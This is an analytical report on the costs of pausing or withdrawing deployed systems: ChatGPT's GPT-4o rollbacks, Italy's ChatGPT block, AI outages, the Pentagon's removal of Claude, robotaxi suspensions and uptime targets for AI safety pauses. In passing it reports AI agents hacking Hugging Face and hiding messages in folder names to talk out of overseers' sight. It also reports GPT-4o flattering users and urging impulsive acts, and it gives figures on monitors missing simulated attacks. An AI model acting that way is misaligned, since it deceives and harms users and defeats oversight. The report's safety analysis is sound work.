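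The lawsuit may also reveal more about the early decisions. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the on-call staff's advice on 27 June or the repair on 5 and 6 July.

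## Withdrawing AI models that people and agencies depend on

ChatGPT kept running during OpenAI's research pauses in 2026. Withdrawing a model that people already use is harder than pausing research, because users notice at once and some object. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o, or a version of it, from ChatGPT three times. The first withdrawal, in April 2025, removed an update that flattered users too much, and was the only one made for safety. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, and retired GPT-4o in February 2026 because few people still chose it.

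### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

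Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody formally flagged sycophancy. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. The company decided that these results outweighed the testers' impressions.

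The trial was a poor check on this fault, since people tend to approve of a model that flatters them. OpenAI had also trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The testers were in a similar position to the engineers before the *Challenger* launch, because they had only their judgement to set against the company's numbers.

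OpenAI watched the new version over the weekend and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was in use for up to five days.

Users never lost the service, because OpenAI still had a working earlier version and could move traffic to it gradually. Knight Capital's rollback had spread its fault to more servers, and a rollback at Cloudflare would have taken too long. By rolling back, OpenAI gave up only the update's improvements, so it could have justified the decision on fairly weak evidence, and delaying the launch would have had an even smaller downside.

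The company has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely and user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy.

### Removal and return in August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) added that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

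OpenAI made both decisions for commercial reasons. It withdrew GPT-4o to replace it with a newer product, then restored it to satisfy customers. GPT-5 was already available and OpenAI considered it better, but these users did not accept it as a replacement for the model they knew. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, the same protest would have put pressure on the company to restore a model it believed was harmful.

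### The lawsuits and the retirement of 2026

Later that August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him. In November, the plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits accused the company of releasing the model too early and causing psychological harm. Four of those lawsuits concerned suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death.

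Raine died about two weeks before the April update, so whatever behaviour his parents complain of predates it. The rollback could not have removed that behaviour, because it returned users to an earlier version of the same model. If the allegations are correct, OpenAI withdrew the most obviously flattering version but kept a dangerous one in service for months.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It cited low use, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share understates the model's importance to the people who could still use it, because only paying subscribers had access after August 2025. It could also represent many people. For comparison, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be half a million.

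The lawsuits may have influenced the timing, but the terms of the retirement do not look like those of a safety withdrawal. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company kept selling access to GPT-4o through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. If OpenAI had thought the model too dangerous for the public, it would have had reason to close or at least restrict that access too.

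Organisations got more help with the change than individuals did. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers them a limited time to keep using selected older models while they adapt their work. Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some individual users were building their own versions of the model.

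### Italy's ChatGPT block of 2023

Protests show that some users care about a model, but they are a poor measure of how much work is lost without it. Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT provided an early natural experiment. The country's data protection authority announced the block on 31 March 2023, and it took effect the next day. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

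Researchers measured the effect using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change over the same days in countries that kept access, a method called difference-in-differences. If Italian and foreign programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend, the block caused any gap that opened after it began.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. The chance that an Italian user published a finished version of a program fell by about half over the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

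Many Italians looked for a way around the block. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of a hard-to-detect form of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week. The two economists suggested that programmers lost time finding these workarounds.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. The study found no significant effect on overall output over the first four working days without ChatGPT, although Italian users closed fewer issues (logged bugs and requests). That drop was mainly among experienced users. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later,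 did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

The authors attribute this to ChatGPT often giving wrong answers about code in 2023, which beginners had trouble spotting. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

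Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners. They studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. Productivity in Italy, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the block. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

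Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier study covered too few days to capture the full effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimates show a fall of about 8% in the first week. The two teams also measured different outcomes. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. The teams also used different cutoffs to separate beginners from experienced users, so the effect on beginners is still unsettled.

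The stock market reacted more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the block. Lost work alone could hardly explain this, because even a firm that earned nothing for four weeks would lose only about a thirteenth of a year's profit, and a share price normally reflects many years of profits. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules to come.

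All these results date from when ChatGPT was a few months old and much weaker than current models. They also probably understate the losses a full withdrawal would have caused even then. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, was still available in Italy, and users could get around the block with a VPN, which would not have worked if OpenAI had switched the model off.

### What people lose in an AI outage

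Outages cut off users everywhere at once, so their effect is closer to that of an unannounced pause. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during the outages, according to SMU in Singapore, where the research was done. Lower volume is not necessarily a loss to society, but the paper also found that trading with AI assistance made share prices more informative in the long run.

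Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a much larger record of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers in 2025 and 2026. In 14% of the hours studied, at least one of the 17 companies that build their own models was having a disruption that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and a day. Many of these disruptions would have affected only some users.

Wu matched the outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated programs trade with one another. The blockchain records both when someone releases a new trading program and what existing programs do, so Wu could see which of the two depended on AI. The table gives the number of accounts releasing a new program around an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, as a share of the usual number:

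| Day | Accounts releasing a program | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49% to 92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57% to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51% to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90% to 169% |

Total releases over the four days were about 15% below normal, a loss of 0.6 of a usual day's releases. An eight-hour outage may therefore lose operators more than eight hours of work, even after some of the delayed programs appear on the third day. The true loss could be almost nothing or twice this estimate. The same operators released other kinds of program at close to the normal rate, so a general interruption to their work is a less likely explanation.

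During outages, programs already in use kept trading on price differences between exchanges at 99% of their normal rate. These programs must act within milliseconds, much faster than a large AI model can answer, so their owners use AI to write them, not to run them. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall sharply during outages. Wu could not explain the drop, but its timing did not consistently match the start and end of the outages.

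People can also keep some of what they learn from AI. Wu cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, who found that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. The assistant had apparently taught them better ways to handle calls.

Workers who hand over whole tasks may have more trouble. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without AI language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long jobs would take. Some worked overtime. A junior developer said he was unable to "even catch a bug". But several participants understood their work better and felt that it was more their own.

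Ten volunteers are too few to show how common these reactions are. The study also probably missed some of the worst disruption, because people could decline to take part when they most needed ChatGPT, which they could not do in a real withdrawal. One student told the researchers that she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

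### The Pentagon's 180 days to remove Claude

Organisations can take much longer to replace a model. In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. The order followed a contract dispute, not a malfunction. Anthropic had refused to drop terms that barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Still, the six-month period gives some idea of how long a large organisation needs to remove a model from its systems.

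Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. The label lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. The Pentagon was therefore willing to keep using a product it had called a security risk until as late as 2 September.

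Two courts then reached different conclusions about the government's actions:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | The government had unlawfully punished Anthropic and could not enforce the measures challenged there |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases |

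The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Lin also saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order covered the instruction to federal agencies to cut ties but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

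The appeals court considered a separate legal power and ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the decision allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude from its systems. This suggests that the removal was unfinished more than three weeks after the 180 days had run out. The lawsuits may have slowed it down, so the delay can't be attributed to technical difficulty alone. Officials chose the 180-day limit, and some offices may have needed much less time.

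The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the military considered necessary. A similar fear could make customers wary of any supplier that can pause its models. A supplier that can stop a dangerous model can also cut off a customer, so buyers may want contracts that limit when the supplier can stop a model.

### What determines the cost of withdrawal

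The cost depends heavily on whether users have a substitute that already works for them. The table compares the notice they received and what they could use instead:

| Withdrawal | Notice | Available substitute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | The previous version, supplied automatically |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Little or none | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models, or GPT-4o through the API |
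| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About a day | GitHub Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Up to 180 days | Models from other suppliers, after replacement work |

Suppose an organisation loses $1 million each day it works without a model, and a fault in the model could cause a $1 billion loss, half of which a pause would avoid. If the organisation needs 180 days to bring in a replacement, stopping at once costs $180 million and the pause threshold is 36%. If it can switch in a day, the threshold is 0.2%. The danger is the same in both cases, but an organisation that needs 180 days to switch could reasonably keep running the model on evidence that should lead one that needs a day to stop.

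Advance notice reduces disruption by letting people finish projects and test a replacement. It works well for a planned retirement but is often impossible in an emergency, when waiting prolongs the danger. An organisation that may have to stop suddenly therefore needs a fallback in advance. The disruption also depends heavily on whether the work can wait, as do the losses from cloud outages. Wu's traders could release a program a few days late, while a hospital may need an answer within minutes.

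The disruption from withdrawing a model also depends on how people use it. A team that uses AI to write software can keep running that software without the model, but a product that sends every customer's question to the model stops working immediately. Dependence can also grow without anyone choosing it, as workers lose practice at a task or never learn to do it unaided.

Emotional attachment is harder to deal with, because a user who regards a model as a companion may not accept a technically better one as a replacement. Losing the model can cause real distress, which a company should weigh when deciding whether to withdraw it. But a model that flatters people may harm them and also make them more attached to it, so strong protest against its removal is poor evidence that it was safe.

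## Suspending robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis are taxis that software drives with nobody at the wheel. When they stop running, passengers can usually find a car with a human driver instead. But if the software is the safer driver, a pause may cause more injuries than it prevents. In 2023, California suspended every driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In November 2026, it barred Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from freeways but let it keep carrying passengers on city streets.

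### Cruise's collision and the missing footage

On 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again. Pulling over after a crash normally clears the road, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

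The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars. According to its suspension order (California DMV, 2023), Cruise met with officials the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, without mentioning that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

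The DMV suspended Cruise on 24 October, eleven days after it received the full video. If it had seen that video on 3 October and taken as long to decide, it would have acted on 14 October. The missing footage may therefore have kept the cars on the road for ten extra days.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons for the suspension: the cars were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and the burden of proof was on Cruise if it wanted its permits back.

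The DMV had tried a smaller limit that August, halving Cruise's permitted San Francisco fleet of 300 after a car hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of dangerous situations its cars meet, but the remaining cars run the same software. After the October collision, there was no obvious road type to exclude, since a car can hit a pedestrian on almost any city street. A narrower limit would also have relied on Cruise to report honestly where its cars made mistakes.

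Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say in *Rise of the machines*, a study of driverless car crashes, that the collision was enough to damage public confidence and shut the programme down. The collision was probably not the only cause, since General Motors kept funding Cruise for more than a year afterwards.

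### Permits, recalls and voluntary pauses

A state regulator can use its permit authority to stop a fleet directly, but only within that state. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, oversees recalls, which apply nationwide. In a recall, a company declares a safety defect and has to remedy it. NHTSA can also order a recall after an investigation. A recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road. Waymo owns its cars, so it can often install the remedy as a software update without bringing them in.

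| Power | Who normally decides | Where it applies | Does driving stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permit | State regulator | One state | Yes, as far as the order requires |
| Federal recall | The company, which reports to NHTSA | Nationwide | Only if the remedy limits driving |
| Voluntary pause | The company | Wherever the company chooses | Yes, as far as the company chooses |

A company may file a recall after it has already updated its cars to fix the problem. Waymo had done so when it filed a recall in December 2025 because its cars sometimes drove off before a stopped school bus had turned off its flashing lights, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The update may not have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 why Waymo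 cars were still passing stopped school buses, and that most of the violations had happened after the update.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The first recall was for cars that might not obey police officers directing traffic, and Waymo had finished updating those cars on 6 November. The second was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no fix for that defect yet and is keeping the cars off freeways until it has one, so this recall works as a pause on freeway driving.

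### Waymo's pauses

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to much of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, some Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service in the city until the next day. Waymo said its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff could not answer them quickly. Because the cars all depended on the same remote staff, one power failure delayed many of them. A common fault can disable several sensors in a refinery in the same way.

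The freeway problems began in Phoenix in April 2026. Cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, records that the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

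Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June a more senior safety board decided on a recall. Waymo began resuming freeway driving with new software on 25 June, after a pause of just over five weeks.

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it updated the software to reduce the risk (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but on 9 November three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

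The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, calling its driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the ban would last until Waymo showed it had taken effective corrective action. Waymo could end the May pause once it was satisfied with its own fix, but this time it has to convince a regulator.

By 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway driving in its other markets too, although the DMV's order did not apply there. This was reasonable, since cars in Phoenix could have the same fault as cars in California. The pause also left most of the service running. Waymo had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, though other reports count 15 areas in total. Fortune reported that the company was still giving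 more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

### Limiting a pause by place or weather

Both companies' pauses left some driving in place:

| Date | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Half of Cruise's permitted San Francisco fleet | The other half |
| October 2023 | All of Cruise's driverless cars, first in California and then nationwide | Permission to test with a safety driver |
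| December 2025 | Waymo in San Francisco, during a power failure | Waymo in other cities |
| May 2026 | Waymo on freeways, and all service in Atlanta and San Antonio | City streets elsewhere |
| November 2026 | Waymo on freeways | City streets |

Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. It had no final fix, so by 20 April it had changed its maps and tightened its weather limits, according to NHTSA. These limits were evidently not enough, because in May Waymo paused service entirely in Atlanta and San Antonio over continuing problems with flooded roads, according to an unofficial copy of a Verge report.

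A limited pause needs a boundary that the company can apply reliably. Waymo could not tell its cars to avoid closed lanes, because the fault was that the cars did not always recognise them. It had to exclude all freeways, which it could identify from its maps. Power companies have a similar problem when they lack the switches to cut power to only the dangerous part of a circuit.

A wider suspension stops more safe driving, but it depends less on the faulty part of the software. Many passengers' trips took much longer without freeways.

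### Does pausing a safer driver cost lives?

In its own comparison with human drivers, Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

The comparison group is all human-driven passenger vehicles on city streets in the same areas, including those with drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, and for the roughly one-third of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Its staff have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and outsiders can download the data.

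These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from stopping the whole fleet. In an earlier update, Waymo said its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. If average human drivers covered those miles instead, a one-week stop would lead to about (3.77 − 0.67) × 4, or 12, more injury crashes. Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

This harm from a pause is real and falls on people outside the company, but passengers probably wouldn't behave as the calculation assumes. Some would take a bus or stay at home, and others would hire a professional driver, who may be safer or more dangerous than average. Waymo points out that no public data allows a comparison with taxi drivers.

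It is also harder to show that a pause causes deaths than that it causes injuries. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance it has covered would result in only about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the general finding. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read each crash report and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study still relies on Waymo for the mileage, since federal rules do not require companies to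 report it.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said people should judge robotaxis on data from millions of miles and not overreact to a viral video or a single incident, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. This is a good argument against stopping a whole fleet after one crash, but a much weaker one against a limited pause.

### Why the average does not settle it

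A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous in particular conditions. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Neither IIHS nor Waymo compared crash rates on freeways, where the closed-lane fault appeared.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles. On ordinary roads it has one injury crash per million miles, where human drivers would have four. In freeway construction zones, which make up 100,000 of those miles, it has 50 per million, where human drivers would have 10. Overall, the fleet still has 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. Leaving the construction zones to human drivers would prevent four crashes, while stopping the whole fleet and having people drive all of those miles would cause about 296 more.

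Suppose the company can avoid the construction zones only by giving up another 10 million freeway miles. The pause still prevents four crashes in the zones, but it reduces crashes overall only if the software prevents fewer than 0.4 crashes per million of the other freeway miles. If the software prevented three per million, as it does on ordinary roads, the pause would prevent four crashes and cause 30. The decision therefore depends on a freeway comparison that Waymo has not yet published.

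The software's safety advantage may be smaller on freeways, because people have fewer crashes per mile there than on city streets, which leaves less room for improvement. A car travelling at speed through a construction zone could also kill several workers, yet this would add only one to a simple count of crashes. The workers bear this risk without having chosen to ride in the car.

In May, Waymo said its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist (2026). That figure does not separate freeways from city streets either.

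None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury, which is reassuring but could be luck. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance that all 11 ended without one. The DMV did not wait for a crash, whereas at Davis-Besse some officials had wanted proof of a leak.

### Whether growth has changed the decisions

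Waymo has grown quickly. It recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and 4,488 in November 2026. These counts are only a rough guide to fleet size, since recalls can cover different versions of the software. By May 2026 the company was giving about 500,000 rides a week and aiming for a million, so it had more to lose from a pause than a year earlier.

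Waymo also seems to have been slower to stop in the autumn than in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In October and early November it kept driving on freeways through eight incidents in just over five weeks, then released an update, and the state stopped it after three more incidents. Commercial pressure could explain the difference, but so could the timing of the incidents. Those in May happened on one day, which made the danger obvious, while the later ones were spread out. Waymo may also have expected its update to work.

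The scope of Waymo's pauses shows no clear trend. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide in both May and November, and kept most of its city service running both times. Cruise is a poor comparison because in its case a person was badly hurt and the regulator believed the company had withheld evidence.

Two companies are too few to tell whether growth in fleet size or revenue makes an operator slower to pause. Alphabet has reported Waymo's revenue combined with that of its other small businesses, so outsiders cannot easily estimate what a week without freeway service costs Waymo. A fair test would also need the number of freeway miles Waymo drove before each pause, since a larger fleet will have more incidents even if its software is no worse.

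## Uptime targets, shutdown drills and fallback models for AI

Companies that sell access to AI models usually try to keep them available more than 99.9% of the time, which leaves very little time for safety pauses. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks this standard is needlessly strict for some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Greenblatt argues in *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice* that powerful AI systems used for research could be offline about 10% of the time with tolerable losses.

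### The case for 90% uptime

A company that must keep an AI system running 99.9% of the time can't tolerate many false alarms from its monitors, because staff may have to pause the system while they investigate each one. The company therefore has to wait for stronger evidence before pausing it, and so misses more real dangers.

Greenblatt compares downtime to a day off. If AI researchers stopped work on one randomly chosen day each week, they would lose about a seventh of their output, perhaps less if other work could fill the gap. By the same reasoning, 10% downtime should reduce productivity by not much more than 10%. A company willing to accept that loss could pause its AI for a few hours or a day over an alarm that might be false, rehearse shutdowns, and suspend some uses whenever the AI met conditions its designers had not planned for.

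A reader who replied to Greenblatt agreed about research but thought that everyday AI tools should aim for 99.99% or 99.999% uptime, which allows 53 or 5 minutes of downtime a year. Some dangerous uses also need high availability. A model that defends a hospital's network could do great harm if it turned against its operators, but the hospital could not go without it for a tenth of the year.

Accepting more false alarms helps only if the monitors then catch more real dangers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in ten trials against 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Checking every session ten times and stopping on any alarm would probably have caught the 12 as well, but with up to ten times as many false alarms. A company with a 90% uptime target might accept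 that many. Catching the other 20 attacks would require a better monitor, however much downtime the company allowed.

### How many false alarms a target allows

A year has 8,760 hours. Suppose each false alarm stops the whole system for four hours and nothing else stops it. If users start N sessions a day and each session has a probability f of raising a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is 365 × N × f a year. The last two columns show the highest f that lets the system meet its uptime target.

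| Uptime target | Downtime allowed per year | Four-hour stops allowed | Highest false alarm rate, 1,000 sessions a day | Highest false alarm rate, 1 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 2 | 1 in 182,500 | 1 in 182.5 million |
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 21 | 1 in 17,400 | 1 in 17.4 million |
| 90% | 876 hours | 219 | 1 in 1,670 | 1 in 1.67 million |

Lowering the uptime target from 99.9% to 90% allows about 110 times as many false alarms. But if the number of sessions grows a thousandfold, so does the number of false alarms, which exceeds the extra allowance.

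Stopping only the session that raised the alarm avoids this. If one session in 1,000 raises a false alarm and loses four hours of an eight-hour job, the company loses 0.05% of its work, whether it runs a thousand sessions or a million. But a million sessions a day would produce 1,000 false alarms, and investigating them at half an hour each would take about 63 people working eight-hour shifts, unless software cleared most of them first.

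A company can also investigate before it stops anything, as OpenAI does under its 30-minute rule. If staff dismissed nine out of ten false alarms within those 30 minutes, the system could tolerate ten times as many false alarms.

Accidental outages count against the same downtime allowance as deliberate stops. In December 2024 an outage took down all of OpenAI's services from 3:17 pm to 7:38 pm, according to BestHub, a technology site. Under a 99.9% target, that would have left time for only one four-hour stop that year. Four hours may also be too short for a serious investigation. OpenAI's two research pauses in 2026 together lasted about six weeks. They were only partial, but a complete six-week stop would mean 1,008 hours of downtime, more than a 90% target allows in a year.

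### Competition between laboratories

If AI does most of a company's research and is down 10% of the time, the company loses 36.5 days a year to an equally fast rival. A three-month lead would last almost two and a half years, and a two-week lead less than five months. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams similarly argue that without cooperation across the industry, careful companies that withdraw models may fall behind careless ones.

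However, OpenAI has already accepted a loss of this size. Its monitoring adds 20% overhead, so a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less of the monitored work. The Next Web reported that the monitoring covers all training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, as well as all inference with Astra. Adding 10% downtime would bring the total loss to 25%. That would be harder for one company to accept alone, although better monitoring might reduce the downtime.

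A company can weaken its safeguards because of a rival's behaviour, even if its own view of the danger hasn't changed. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax some safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

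The disadvantage would largely disappear if every leading company accepted the same downtime. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Agents with unfinished work

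The comparison with a day off holds only if work can resume where it stopped. An agent interrupted halfway through a long task may have to start again, in which case 10% downtime reduces its output by far more than 10%.

With 219 four-hour stops a year, the system runs for 7,884 hours, or an average of 36 hours between stops. If stops come at random and each one forces the current task to start over, the expected running time needed to finish a task of T hours is 36 × (e^(T/36) − 1). Saving progress every hour limits each loss to less than an hour of work.

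| Length of task | Running time if every stop wipes out the task | Running time with hourly saves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 9 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 36 hours | 62 hours | 36.5 hours |
| 72 hours | 230 hours | 73 hours |

These figures leave out the downtime itself, which adds another 11% to calendar time. Without saved progress, Greenblatt's estimate is reasonably accurate for an eight-hour task but poor for one that takes several days. Hourly saves almost remove the problem, as long as they are quick and include everything the agent needs.

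An agent's work also depends on things outside its computer. It may have paid for only one half of a trip, or a price may have changed during the stop. Before resuming, it has to check what has happened since its state was saved, and staff may need to reverse some actions by hand.

A saved copy can also preserve the fault that led to the pause. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in July 2026, it happened to erase the message board its agents had been using. Restoring everything from a backup would have brought the messages back. Even without the board, agents had found a new way to communicate by 8 July, by hiding messages in folder names.

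### Different targets for different uses

The uptime a company should aim for depends more on what people use a model for than on the model itself, so the same model may need several targets.

| Use | Effect of a sudden four-hour stop | Reasonable response to an uncertain alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | Delays experiments | Stop the run and investigate |
| Consumer chat | Interrupts users, many of whom can wait | Switch to an earlier model |
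| Business interface | Can break customers' own products | Restrict the risky feature, or switch to a tested substitute |
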